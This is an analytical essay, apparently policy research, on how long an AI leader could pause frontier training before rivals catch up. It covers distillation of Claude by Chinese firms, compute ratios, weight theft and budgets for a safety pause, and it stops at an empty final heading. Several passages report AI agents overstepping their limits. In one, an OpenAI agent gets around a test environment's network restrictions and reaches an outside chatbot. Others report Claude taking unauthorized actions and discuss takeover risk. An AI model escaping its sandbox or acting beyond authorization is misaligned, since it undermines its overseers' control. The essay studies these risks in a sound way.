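Between August 2 and 13, five rivals (Alibaba, Meta, xAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek) each released a model that appears in Epoch AI's data. The best, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 157.1 points, below the 161.7 of GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released in April.

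These releases are almost no evidence of how quickly the five companies could catch a halted OpenAI. Work on the models had begun before the pause, and the companies would probably have released them anyway. A rival that started a new training run to take advantage of the pause might have had no model to release for months.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, argued in mid-August that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported. By September 1, however, Anthropic too had paused some of its AI work after incidents involving Claude, then resumed most of it, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

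According to the Beijing Business Daily's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze the setup of some reinforcement learning environments and paused nonessential training. If OpenAI and Anthropic slow down at around the same time, we can't tell from the gap between them how fast either would have caught up with the other.

### Eleven days in September

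The second pause was broader. On September 20, an OpenAI agent got around the network restrictions of a test environment and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools.

In November, OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* that the halt had lasted from September 20 to October 1. ChatGPT and the service that lets other companies build on OpenAI's public models kept working throughout. According to Condon, OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again.

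A pause can delay research by more or less time than it lasts. The delay to OpenAI's research may have been longer than eleven days. The company decided to start a new training run with more safety measures instead of resuming the one in which the incident happened, so it lost some of the earlier work. But researchers could still use the break to plan experiments or write code that didn't require the halted models.

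The halt also overlapped with the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. That model already existed, but someone watching only OpenAI's products might have taken its absence as a sign that the company's research was falling behind. Rivals' releases during those eleven days could not have shown their response to the halt, because a new model usually takes much longer than that to train.

### Too short to measure

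At 14 points a year, the index record rises by about half a point in two weeks and 0.4 points in eleven days. The uncertainty in a single score is around five times as large. Even if OpenAI had stopped completely while every rival continued at the average pace, nobody could have detected the change in the gap from these scores. A follower would need about two months to gain as much as the uncertainty in one score.

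OpenAI's position also made its two-week pause a poor test of how long a leader can stop before rivals catch up. Its best public model and Anthropic's were less than a point apart in August, so OpenAI had no clear lead over Anthropic. The companies about five months behind would probably have needed months to catch up, so a two-week pause was too short to show how long they would take.

OpenAI led the index again when it released GPT-6 Astra after the August pause, and GPT-6.2 Astra tied for first after the September one. A company can therefore probably stop important work for a couple of weeks without losing its place for long. This is useful to a developer that needs to repair a faulty test environment, but a government can't infer from it whether it could stop its industry for six months or a year.

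### The year GPT-4 stayed in front

An older episode comes closer to a natural experiment because the public frontier barely moved, as it would during a pause. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by April 2024 the record score had risen only from 126.2 to 127.6 points, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI found that the first Chinese model to match GPT-4 arrived in May 2024, after 14 months, the longest lag in its data.

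Those 14 months are a rough catch-up time for a leader whose public models had stalled. But American companies kept doing research and training new models, and Chinese developers could learn from what they published. China's industry was also just getting started with models of this kind. It isn't known how many months behind China was when GPT-4 came out, so one can't tell whether catching up took more or less time than that. AI also did far less of the research then than it does now.

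Measuring catch-up time properly would require a clear leader to stop all work on improving its models for at least several months, starting on a known date. Independent testers would have to test the leader's best internal model at the start, then give the same private tests to its followers' best internal models every month until one matched it.

The testers would also need to know how much compute the follower was using, whether it had changed its effort, and what it could still learn from the leader. Otherwise they would not know whether the catch-up time from one race applied to another.

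Such a test might give some information before the follower caught up. Take the follower from the earlier month-by-month example, which is six months behind and gets 80 percent of its progress from copying, and compare it with an equally fast one that copies nothing. If one month of their progress before the halt equals one month on Epoch AI's trend, these are the gains each would make:

| Time since the halt | Follower that copies | Follower that copies nothing | Difference |
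|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.9 points | 3.5 points | 0.6 points |
| 6 months | 4.8 points | 7.0 points | 2.2 points |

After three months, the difference is much too small to measure with today's scores. After six, it's about as large as the uncertainty in a single score, and the follower that copies nothing has already caught up. So a leader couldn't rely on a short trial pause to find out which kind of follower it had. It would need more precise tests, or evidence about copying gathered before the pause.

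## How much of a rival's progress comes from the leader

In Gan's model, a six-month lead gives a year of catch-up time only if the follower gets about 80 percent of its progress from the leader. Nobody has measured the real share. Most of the evidence consists of counts of attempts to copy, which don't show how much followers gained from them. Much of it also comes from companies that want governments to act against copying.

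What happens to this help after a halt depends on how the follower gets it:

| Source of help | What the follower gets | After the leader stops |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Answers and reasoning to train on | Shrinks as the follower nears the best model it can use |
| Published or leaked methods | Ideas it doesn't have to discover | Old ideas stay useful, but the leader adds few new ones |
| Staff who change employers | Experience that nobody has written down | Continues, with little new to pass on |
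| Stolen weights | The model itself | One theft closes the gap at once |

### 151 million exchanges

A developer distils a rival's model by sending it a huge number of questions and training its own model to predict the answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes this as a kind of synthetic data, training data that a model has written. The most useful answers include a *reasoning trace*, the working that a model writes before its conclusion.

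In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
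|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

According to Anthropic, Alibaba added an instruction to its requests that made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on the results. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI similarly accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Qwen3.7-Max and Kimi K3 determined China's measured lag in July, so copying probably shortened that lag.

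We can't work out how much shorter from the counts of exchanges, because an exchange may be one brief question or part of a long programming session. Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and Anthropic knows only that Moonshot saved at least some of the answers.

### Core or supplement?

The three agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". But distillation costs much less than original research, so a company might do a great deal of it for a modest gain. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models used to train DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before either of those models existed. They may have meant later versions of R1 and V3.

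The timing of China's progress doesn't clearly support the agencies either. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the American think tank SCSP estimates that the gap on Epoch AI's index fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies trace the campaigns to "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing came before or soon after the earliest distillation they describe, and the gap widened while the campaigns continued. But earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and American companies may have sped up in 2025. SCSP concedes that benchmark scores can't separate a follower's own progress from what it copied.

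Several commentators think that Chinese companies could manage without distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation gives a model a useful start in learning to reason but is far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a permanent cut-off would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent companies most, because large technology firms such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data. Chan (2026) told Congress that the distillation campaigns were serious but did "not fully explain" China's progress.

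Anthropic has reasons to stress copying, since it competes with Chinese companies and campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports and for action against distillation. It says its own research found "significant uplift" from distillation but gives no figures. The AI Futures Project, whose one-year estimate relies on Chinese copying, wants to persuade the United States that it has time to slow down.

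Chinese sources have interests too. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes an expert who calls the accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic. The expert used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused of buying transcripts of conversations with Claude.

### What distillation adds in experiments

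Independent experiments confirm that distillation works, but on much smaller models. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, an open model, on reasoning from three commercial models and compared the results with training on questions and final answers alone.

| Training | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (harder problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
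| Reasoning from a commercial model | 52 to 55% | 12 to 16% |

On the easier test, the reasoning made a very large difference. On the harder one, it added one to five percentage points to the small model's gain from questions and answers alone. Because the model started below 1 percent, some of its gain may have come from learning how to present its answers. Neither result can be extrapolated to a company like Alibaba, whose models are already strong.

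*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same data. Reinforcement learning did more to raise the chance that a model's first answer was right, while distillation did more to raise the chance that at least one of many attempts was right. A serious copier would therefore probably use distillation to help the model solve more problems at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning to make it solve them reliably.

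This complicates Gan's equations, which simply add diffusion to the follower's own research. If diffusion also makes that research more productive, a follower that loses access to the leader's answers gets less from its own training too. But a follower that has already distilled the leader's model can keep improving with reinforcement learning and may overtake that model.

### Which model can the follower copy?

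Rivals can keep distilling the leader's models after a halt as long as the leader keeps selling access to them. The AI Futures Project's simplest form of pause would have companies spend all their compute on serving customers, so rivals could still copy the frozen models.

But a follower can distil only the models it can access. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Claude Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which it offers to the public. If the leader keeps its best model private, distillation can bring a follower only up to the level of the leader's best public model.

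The effect could be large. The follower in the month-by-month example is six months behind the leader's best model, and the leader's best public model is two months behind its best private one. The table gives the catch-up time for this follower if all its diffusion is distillation, and for one that gets only half its progress from distillation.

| Follower's initial progress from distillation | Leader's best model already public | Best model stays private | Leader releases it when it halts |
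|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.1 months | 18.0 months | 9.7 months |
| 50% | 8.3 months | 9.5 months | 7.3 months |

A leader that stops training and releases its strongest model to make up for lost income could therefore have much less time than it expected before the follower catches up. The release speeds up the follower less if the follower does more of its own research.

A halt by one company may barely slow distillation, because the follower can distil from a different model. Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's cyber skills, gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. Followers can also distil from open models, which Lambert suggests may be easier in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. The gains from distillation would run out only if all the models better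 than the follower's stopped improving, which is a reason for a country to pause instead of a single company.

Followers also use the leader's models as research assistants. Alibaba used Claude to build training environments and study model designs, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. Gan assumes each developer gets help only from its own models, so this access makes the catch-up time shorter than the formulas give.

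The earlier estimate from OpenAI's task data, in which the speed-up from AI rose from 1.3 in March to 1.85 in October, gives a rough idea of the difference. If the speed-up rose steadily, a follower seven months behind, with constant resources equal to the leader's, would need seven months to repeat that progress with its own agents, but six if it had the October agents from the first day. It would save more time if the speed-up had risen more sharply.

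### Published methods and the people who know them

A published method saves a follower the failed experiments that led to it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. It argues that companies with little compute probably won't find new methods much faster than their richer rivals. These companies can still replicate a method once they know it works.

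Chinese companies also publish important methods of their own. Chan's main example is DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which Z.ai has adopted. A standard model compares each piece of a text with every earlier piece, which takes a lot of computation when the text is long. DeepSeek's method compares each piece with only a limited number of selected earlier pieces. Moonshot developed another design that handles up to a million pieces of text with much less memory and computation. DeepSeek and Moonshot could not have got these designs by distilling Claude, because a model's answers don't reveal how its developer built it.

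These methods mostly make models cheaper to train or run, which matters a great deal to a follower with few chips. This kind of work would continue through an American halt. Such work is weaker evidence that Chinese companies could be the first to find the next big source of capability.

The leader's publications remain available after it pauses, so the follower may still have months of ideas to try. A pause could even produce new ideas for the follower to use. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies publish most of their safety research, but concedes that this work is hard to separate from research that makes models more capable. Its proposal would let companies withhold code that reveals a model's design.

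The evidence on staff movement is thin. According to Epoch AI, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. The vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Few people are therefore likely to carry secrets from American companies to Chinese ones, although one senior researcher could know a lot.

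A halt wouldn't stop people from leaving. Researchers whose projects are on hold might be more willing to join a company that is still training new models. They would know about private models as well as public ones, so what they could pass on wouldn't be limited to public models, as distillation is.

### How many chips does the follower have?

The follower has to use its own chips to discover whatever it can't copy. American companies have many more chips, but estimates of how many more differ widely. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best. Manufacturers, mostly in Taiwan, also probably made about a hundred times as many of the American chips. Multiplying the two figures gives an American advantage of about 400 to 1.

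Five months later, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cited an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That gives Nvidia a 25-to-1 advantage, but the comparison leaves out other manufacturers on both sides. Chan reports that Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026 and that Cambricon, another Chinese company, plans to make 500,000.

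Chinese developers have more compute than Chinese factories supply. Anthropic says they smuggle American chips into China and rent others in data centres abroad. It cites a criminal case over $2.5 billion worth of servers and a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in Southeast Asia. The total American advantage in compute is therefore much smaller. Parrack estimates it at about nine to one, and another study cited by Anthropic puts it at roughly eleven to one if the United States tightens its restrictions.

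Gan's formula for a follower that learns nothing from the leader turns these ratios into an estimate of how long a follower would need without any help. Assume a six-month lead, and suppose that all copying ends on the day the leader stops:

| Leader's compute advantage | Catch-up time with no further copying |
|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 (leading companies, Parrack) | 7.6 months |
| 9 to 1 (whole countries, Parrack) | 10.9 months |
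| 11 to 1 (whole countries, tighter controls) | 11.8 months |

By this calculation, the leader could pause for less than a year even if it completely prevented copying during the pause. The earlier figure of 18 months assumes that the follower's own research is much weaker than Chinese developers' compute suggests.

Preventing copying earlier would also increase the lead itself. Anthropic thinks closing loopholes in chip controls and preventing distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. With a lead of that size, a Chinese company with 3.5 times less compute than the leader would need about 11 to 15 months to catch up without copying. But the larger lead is a policy target, and *2028* gives no calculation for it.

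### Could a pause protect the lead?

Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't have to train anything and needs only enough chips to run the model. Companies can count the suspicious accounts used for distillation, but they may never notice a successful theft of weights, so there are no comparable figures for theft.

The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a major country's intelligence service. If so, racing ahead does little to widen the actual gap, because China could steal each new model soon after the leader builds it. The project argues that slowing down while rushing to improve security might leave the United States with a larger lead once AI becomes superhuman.

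This is possible, but only if theft is likely and the leader can prevent it fairly quickly. Suppose the follower needs 12 months to catch up by legitimate means and no time at all after a theft. A three-month pause then leaves the leader with nine months. The leader comes out ahead on average only if the chance of theft without a pause is high enough:

| Catch-up time and pause | Pause prevents all theft | Pause halves the risk | Pause cuts the risk by a quarter |
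|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, 3-month pause | 25% | 40% | 57% |
| 12 months, 6-month pause | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 7.6 months, 3-month pause | 39% | 57% | 72% |

Each percentage is the lowest chance of theft at which pausing gives a longer expected catch-up time than racing. If security is as poor as the AI Futures Project believes, the chance of theft might well be above 40 percent, but the project doesn't estimate it. A six-month pause is much harder to justify on these grounds alone.

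The calculation assumes that the leader can't improve security just as well while it keeps training. If the work mainly needs money and engineers, the leader could do it without stopping and keep the whole 12 months. A pause is more useful if the security work takes calendar time, for example to replace hardware or check staff, and the next model would be ready before the work is done.

A pause also makes a single theft more damaging. Suppose a thief steals a racing leader's model but then has to rely on its own research, and the leader's research is 1.9 times as fast as the thief's. After a year, the leader is again almost six months of its own progress ahead. A paused leader doesn't regain its lead, and the stolen model remains as good as its own best one. The leader would have to restart as soon as it discovered the theft, and it might never discover it.

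So the security argument is strongest for a short pause before the leader trains a model that would be disastrous if stolen. It is much weaker for a long pause after training, unless the leader has already secured the weights.

### Rivals at home

American companies lack most of the advantages over each other that could give the United States extra time against China. They have similar chips, several have developed major methods themselves, and staff can move between them easily. California, where most of them are based, doesn't enforce agreements that forbid people from joining a competitor.

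Some domestic followers may have more compute than the leader. Chan lists Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft as the biggest American spenders, with plans to invest $650 billion in 2026. Meta and Alphabet's Google were behind Anthropic and OpenAI in August. Not all of this money buys the companies research compute, because they also supply other AI developers.

Google, xAI and Moonshot were all 5.3 months behind that month. Gan's formulas give very different catch-up times for the same lag:

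| Follower, 5.3 months behind | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| Twice the leader's research compute, no copying | 3.0 months |
| Equal research compute, no copying | 4.1 months |
| 3.5 times less research compute, no copying | 6.9 months |
| 80% of progress from copying, steady research | 10.7 months |

A domestic rival probably also learns something from the leader. If it got 20 percent of its progress that way and its own research ran at a steady speed, it would need 5.9 months to catch up, less than three weeks longer than the lag. Growth in its compute could easily cancel out those weeks. A company that pauses alone should therefore expect no more time than its calendar lead, and perhaps less.

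## Expert estimates and plans for using the time

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated the American calendar lead at 4 to 8 months and China's catch-up time at about a year. The group says the catch-up time is longer than the lead because China relies on distilling American models and on algorithms that Americans discovered. If China gets four fifths of its progress by copying, the catch-up time under Gan's ratio formula is about twice the lead, or 8 to 16 months.

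The estimate also describes a halt in 2026. The group is confident that the United States should slow down aggressively at around Automated Coder, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Some members would start now, while others think doing so would be neutral or only slightly good. By 2028, China might have more chips of its own, or American companies might be much harder to copy. Anyone who applies the one-year figure to a later halt assumes that such changes cancel out.

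The group thinks a year would substantially reduce the risk if the United States used it wisely. But it thinks slowing down alone gains "at most a year or so", while an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades.

### How far can a country slow down?

According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei argues in his September essay that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead.

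Slowing by six months could mean stopping for six months or working at half speed for a year, since either puts the leader six months behind its original schedule. The rule is exactly right if the follower copies nothing and works as fast as the leader used to. It's cautious if the follower needs a year to close a six-month lead, because the leader could then stop for twice as long. But a rival with equal, growing compute needs only 4.4 months, so a leader following the rule could stop for about seven weeks too long.

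In the earlier ChinaTalk interview, Amodei accepted that China would jump ahead if the United States simply slowed down. He hoped that export controls would create a lead and that American companies could use part of it to work on safety, although he added that the idea might be futile. In his example, they would use six months of a two-year lead. A quarter of today's lead, the same fraction, would be between one and two months.

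The "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain for safety work is a different quantity, the additional time before AI reaches critical levels of capability. He expects companies to gain it by slowing down together, without giving up the American lead. His plan begins with outside evaluators working within each company to check whether it keeps its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

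The figures in circulation therefore measure several things:

| Figure | Who is catching up | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 months (AI Futures Project) | China | Calendar lead |
| About a year (AI Futures Project) | China | Catch-up time after an American halt |
| 2 years, with 6 months for safety (Amodei, to ChinaTalk) | China | Hypothetical calendar lead, and the part to spend |
| An extra 1 to 2 years (Amodei) | Nobody in particular | Time gained by slowing down together |

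### Waiting until AI can do the safety research

Some AI safety researchers have planned in more detail how a single company should spend its lead. They assume that its managers are willing to slow down for several months, and that a rival at home or abroad will overtake the company within 1 to 12 months. They call this period the company's lead, so they use one number for both the calendar lead and the catch-up time. Their plan is a rough draft, and they aren't optimistic about it. With so little time, they think AI systems taking control is arguably still the most likely outcome.

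At first, the company would prepare without slowing down. Once AI made its research staff about three times as fast, the company would treat its models as both a serious danger and a major source of safety research, but would keep training stronger ones. It would pause when the models became capable enough to take over AI research, including safety work, and would use most of its lead for this pause. If people came to trust the models enough, they would then let the models manage further research.

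Leading companies may already be close to the threefold speed-up, judging by the fourfold median that Anthropic's research staff reported. However, OpenAI's task figures suggest a speed-up of less than twofold.

The main reason to delay a pause is that better models can do more safety research in each month of it. The next table assumes that AI can do 80 percent of this research and that people have to do the other 20 percent, such as checking results, at their usual speed. These shares are invented.

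| How fast AI does its share | Speed of safety research as a whole | Work done in a six-month pause, at the ordinary pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast as people | 1.7 times | 10 months |
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 21 months |
| 100 times | 4.8 times | 29 months |

A company that waits until it reaches the second row before pausing gets more than twice as much research from the same six months. Waiting until the third row increases that by only about a third, because people are by then the bottleneck. The company would also have to build far more powerful models first. The planners expect human understanding to limit the work in roughly this way, so they wouldn't normally wait past the second row to pause.

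The AI Futures Project has a similar objection to permanently limiting the share of compute that companies spend on research, because most of the extra time would come while models were still fairly weak.

Gan's simulation of an 18-month takeoff favoured an immediate pause, partly because safety knowledge in the simulation makes every later model safer. The planners aim for AI systems that people can trust with the rest of the work, and expect to learn more by studying more powerful models. If lessons from current models don't carry over to stronger ones, a company that pauses early could spend its lead on the wrong problems.

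### What the reserve is for

The planners would keep part of the lead for after the pause, because the AI systems that took over research would still have to build stronger successors safely while rivals raced to overtake them.

Safe methods may slow research. If they make the leader's research 20 percent slower than an otherwise equal rival's, the leader loses a fifth of a month's progress every month, so a three-month reserve lasts 15 months. If they halve the leader's speed, the same reserve lasts six months.

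The leader would need less lead time if its safety methods took few enough resources for rivals to adopt, because it could give the methods away. Governments could also force rivals to use methods that take more resources, or to stop. The planners would use some of the AI labour available during the pause to make such agreements easier, for example by designing better ways to verify that nobody is secretly training a model.

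A company could also do without a reserve by letting its rival overtake it. It would put everything into safety research and give the results to whoever finished first. The planners think this would show governments and competitors that the company was serious about the danger, but they expect its chief executive to refuse. The rival might also ignore the results. In Gan's simulations, the benefit of a pause depended heavily on how much the follower used what the leader had learned, at least when the danger continued after the first country finished.

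### What is a capability gap good for?

In Gan's formula for a follower that learns nothing from the leader, the capability gap doesn't affect the catch-up time. But if two leaders have the same calendar lead and catch-up time, the one with far more capable models can do much more during a pause. In the table of safety research, a six-month pause yields 21 months' worth of work if the leader's models work at 10 times human speed, and 10 months' worth if they work at twice human speed.

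This advantage comes from how capable the leader's models are, so it would be just as large if the follower were close behind. The gap matters when the leader has to deal with the follower. A leader with much better models could fix weaknesses in its computer systems before the follower's models could find them, and it may have more influence in negotiations.

A leader that restarts before the follower catches up may also be able to rebuild its lead. The following table shows what happens if a leader whose lead equals six months of its own progress pauses for four months and then returns to its old speed. Everyone's own research runs at a steady pace. The leader's research is 1.9 times as fast as the slower follower's, as in Parrack's comparison of leading companies.

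| Follower | Catch-up time before the pause | At the restart | A year after the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets 80% of its progress by copying | 12.1 months | 8.1 months | 11.4 months |
| Slower, copies nothing | 11.4 months | 7.4 months | 18.2 months |
| As fast as the leader, copies nothing | 6.0 months | 2.0 months | 2.0 months |

The leader regains most of its lost lead within a year against the follower that copies, because that follower can't match its speed until the gap has reopened. The leader could then pause for another four months and still be more than seven months ahead. It never regains the lost time against an equally fast follower that copies nothing, so a second four-month pause would use up its remaining lead, even though it started just as far ahead.

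Whether a leader can rebuild its lead affects the choice between an early and a late pause. A leader that can rebuild it could pause briefly now to fix known problems, then pause again when its models can do most of the safety research. For a leader that can't, each month of pausing now leaves one less month for a later pause. It is harder for an American company to rebuild a lead over its American rivals than for the United States to rebuild one over China.

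### Moving at the rival's speed

The planners recommend a different approach if rivals can easily steal the leader's models and methods. If China advances mostly by copying, slowing the United States also slows China. American companies could then slow to the pace China would manage without their help, and might never need to stop completely.

Suppose a dangerous level of capability is 10 units away. The leader can advance 1 unit a month, while the rival can manage only 0.2 with its own research but steals everything else almost at once. Both reach the dangerous level in about 10 months if the leader races, and in about 50 if the leader slows to 0.2 units a month. Slowing down gives the leader more than three extra years and loses it almost none of its real lead, because theft had already made that lead very small.

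It is hard to know how fast the rival would move alone, because outsiders see only its total progress while it is copying. Gan's calibration implied that the follower's own research ran at 0.13 times the leader's speed, while Parrack's comparison of leading companies implies about 0.53. A leader that relied on the lower figure when the higher one was right would soon lose its lead. It might discover the mistake only after the rival had passed it, because the rival's own speed is easiest to observe once there's nothing left to copy.

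Parrack proposes a version of this strategy based on compute. If the United States used some of its lead to improve safety and security, its advantage in chips would still let it match China's research speed. Once their models were equally good, a company with 3.5 times as much research compute as its Chinese counterpart could keep up by using about 29 percent of its research compute, and could put the rest into safety. If it used 57 percent for research, or twice its rival's research compute, it would do research about 1.4 times as fast and begin to pull ahead again.

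The comparison is even more favourable between whole countries. Suppose China puts half its AI compute into research and one American project matches that amount. With a ninefold advantage in compute, the United States would use less than 6 percent of its compute on the project and have 17 times as much as China left for other purposes, such as defending computer networks.

For this reason, Parrack argues that the United States should rely more on its multiyear lead in compute than on its models' lead of a few months. Relying on compute helps a leader that plans to keep developing its models. If the leader stops completely, its rival's shortage of chips still lengthens the catch-up time, but the leader's own extra chips don't improve its models until it restarts.

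### A budget for a pause

Suppose the United States accepts the one-year estimate and makes these invented deductions to find its usable safety margin:

| | Months |
|---|---|
| Estimated catch-up time | 12 |
| Allowance for error about the rival | −3 |
| Time to restart | −2 |
| Reserve for after the restart | −3 |
| Usable safety margin | 4 |

If the halt began on January 1, the companies would start training again on May 1 and have a stronger model by July 1. On the best estimate, China would reach the old American level at the end of December. If the estimate were three months too long, China would reach it at the end of September, and the United States would still have its three-month reserve on July 1.

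The allowance for error has to cover models that the rival hasn't released, increases in its compute and uncertainty about how much it copies. It also has to cover differences between skills. Bauschard points out that one country could have the best model for mathematics while another is ahead in robotics or cyberattacks. A rival might catch up in the skill that worries the leader most while its overall score is still well behind. In that case, the budget should use the shorter catch-up time for that skill.

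Restarting takes time because staff have to resume interrupted projects and a large training run can take months. Preparation could shorten the delay. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might generate training data in advance and that their staff could keep making existing models more efficient during a pause. It describes both as loopholes, but they would also help the leader restart quickly if the rival got too close. The disadvantage is that capability would jump further soon after the restart.

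Since nobody knows the true catch-up time, it's worth checking how the same four-month pause and two-month restart would turn out under different assumptions:

| True catch-up time | Time left when the leader starts advancing again |
|---|---|
| 16 months | 10 months |
| 12 months | 6 months |
| 9 months | 3 months |
| 7.6 months | 1.6 months |
| 4.4 months | None: the follower drew level 1.6 months earlier |

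The 7.6 months in the table come from Gan's formula, assuming a six-month lead, 3.5 times as much compute and no copying. The plan just about works in that case but uses up almost half the intended reserve. The 4.4 months are for an equally equipped follower, such as another American company. A company that paused alone for four months, relying on the estimate for China, would lose its lead.

A leader could pause for longer if it had better information. If inspections or better intelligence reduced the allowance for error from three months to one, the pause could last six months instead of four. This two-month gain is smaller than the 2.9 months that Gan calculates for halving the rate of diffusion, but it doesn't require slowing the rival.

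The leader could also decide the length of the pause as it goes, reassessing its rival every month and restarting when the remaining catch-up time falls to eight months. If China had progressed less than expected after four months and still seemed ten months from catching up, the United States could wait another two. The AI Futures Project similarly expects the United States to speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. Monthly reassessment works only if the measurements are good enough, and public scores currently have an uncertainty of about two months.

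### Is a year enough?

A four-month pause is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to spend on safety work. Even the full catch-up time would give the United States only the lower end of that range. This supports Amodei's view that getting that much time requires coordination.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project is more pessimistic. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, and that the American lead is far shorter than that. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with the help companies expect from their own models.

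This doesn't contradict the group's claim that a year would help a lot. Cutting the chance of an AI takeover from 75 to about 40 percent, as in its example, would be a large improvement but would still leave an enormous risk, so the catch-up time can be worth using and still be far too short.

### Would a leader stop?

A long catch-up time helps only if the leader is willing to use it. Amodei opposes a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He prefers to slow down, with legal limits on how fast AI may improve itself. However, he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

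In December 2026, Anthropic's CEO allowed for a pause on stricter conditions. He supported only a global freeze that includes China and that others can verify (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). He considered the chances of China joining "very low" but thought the United States should try (AsiaOne, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too*).

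If other companies take the same position, the catch-up time will matter mainly to governments. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could order a halt with almost no preparation. The group regards the halt as a stopgap until the government can introduce rules that allow some training.

The planners who would wait for more capable models expect that, in practice, companies will train them too quickly and won't stop at the planned point. A promise to pause in a year or two also doesn't bind whoever is in charge by then. The AI Futures Project mentions that a government that intends to slow down at Automated Coder might likewise change its mind before then.

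Leaders might be more willing to slow down if a steadier pace prevented setbacks that would otherwise delay them. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A planned four-month pause that prevented two months of such delays would set a leader back only two months. This argument works best for modest precautions, since avoided accidents seem unlikely to make up for a whole year's pause.

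### Stopping too late

A leader that waits for models capable of taking over safety research has to build those models first. The planners accept some risk of losing control while building them because they think the extra time with more capable models reduces the total risk. If the company found that it couldn't safely contain its models, the planners would consider pausing earlier.

Amodei's warning about AI agents suggests that such a situation could come soon. In September 2026, he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This could happen before Automated Coder, and therefore before some planners would begin to slow down.

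The stopping point is also easy to miss. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, a leader covers about 1 percent of the capability index per month at the beginning and about 17 percent per month near the end. Recognising a month late that the company has reached its planned level therefore makes little difference at the beginning but a large one near the end. The AI Futures Project fears that by the time people agree that Automated Coder has arrived, AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones.

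An early slowdown also has drawbacks, since it delays Automated Coder more than it lengthens the takeoff period and normally uses up some of the lead over China. But it gives companies and governments practice while mistakes are less serious. AI Futures Project members disagree about whether to slow down aggressively now, but all would begin with moderate trials. One option is to require companies to use 5 to 20 percent of their compute for safety research.

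### How the rival might react

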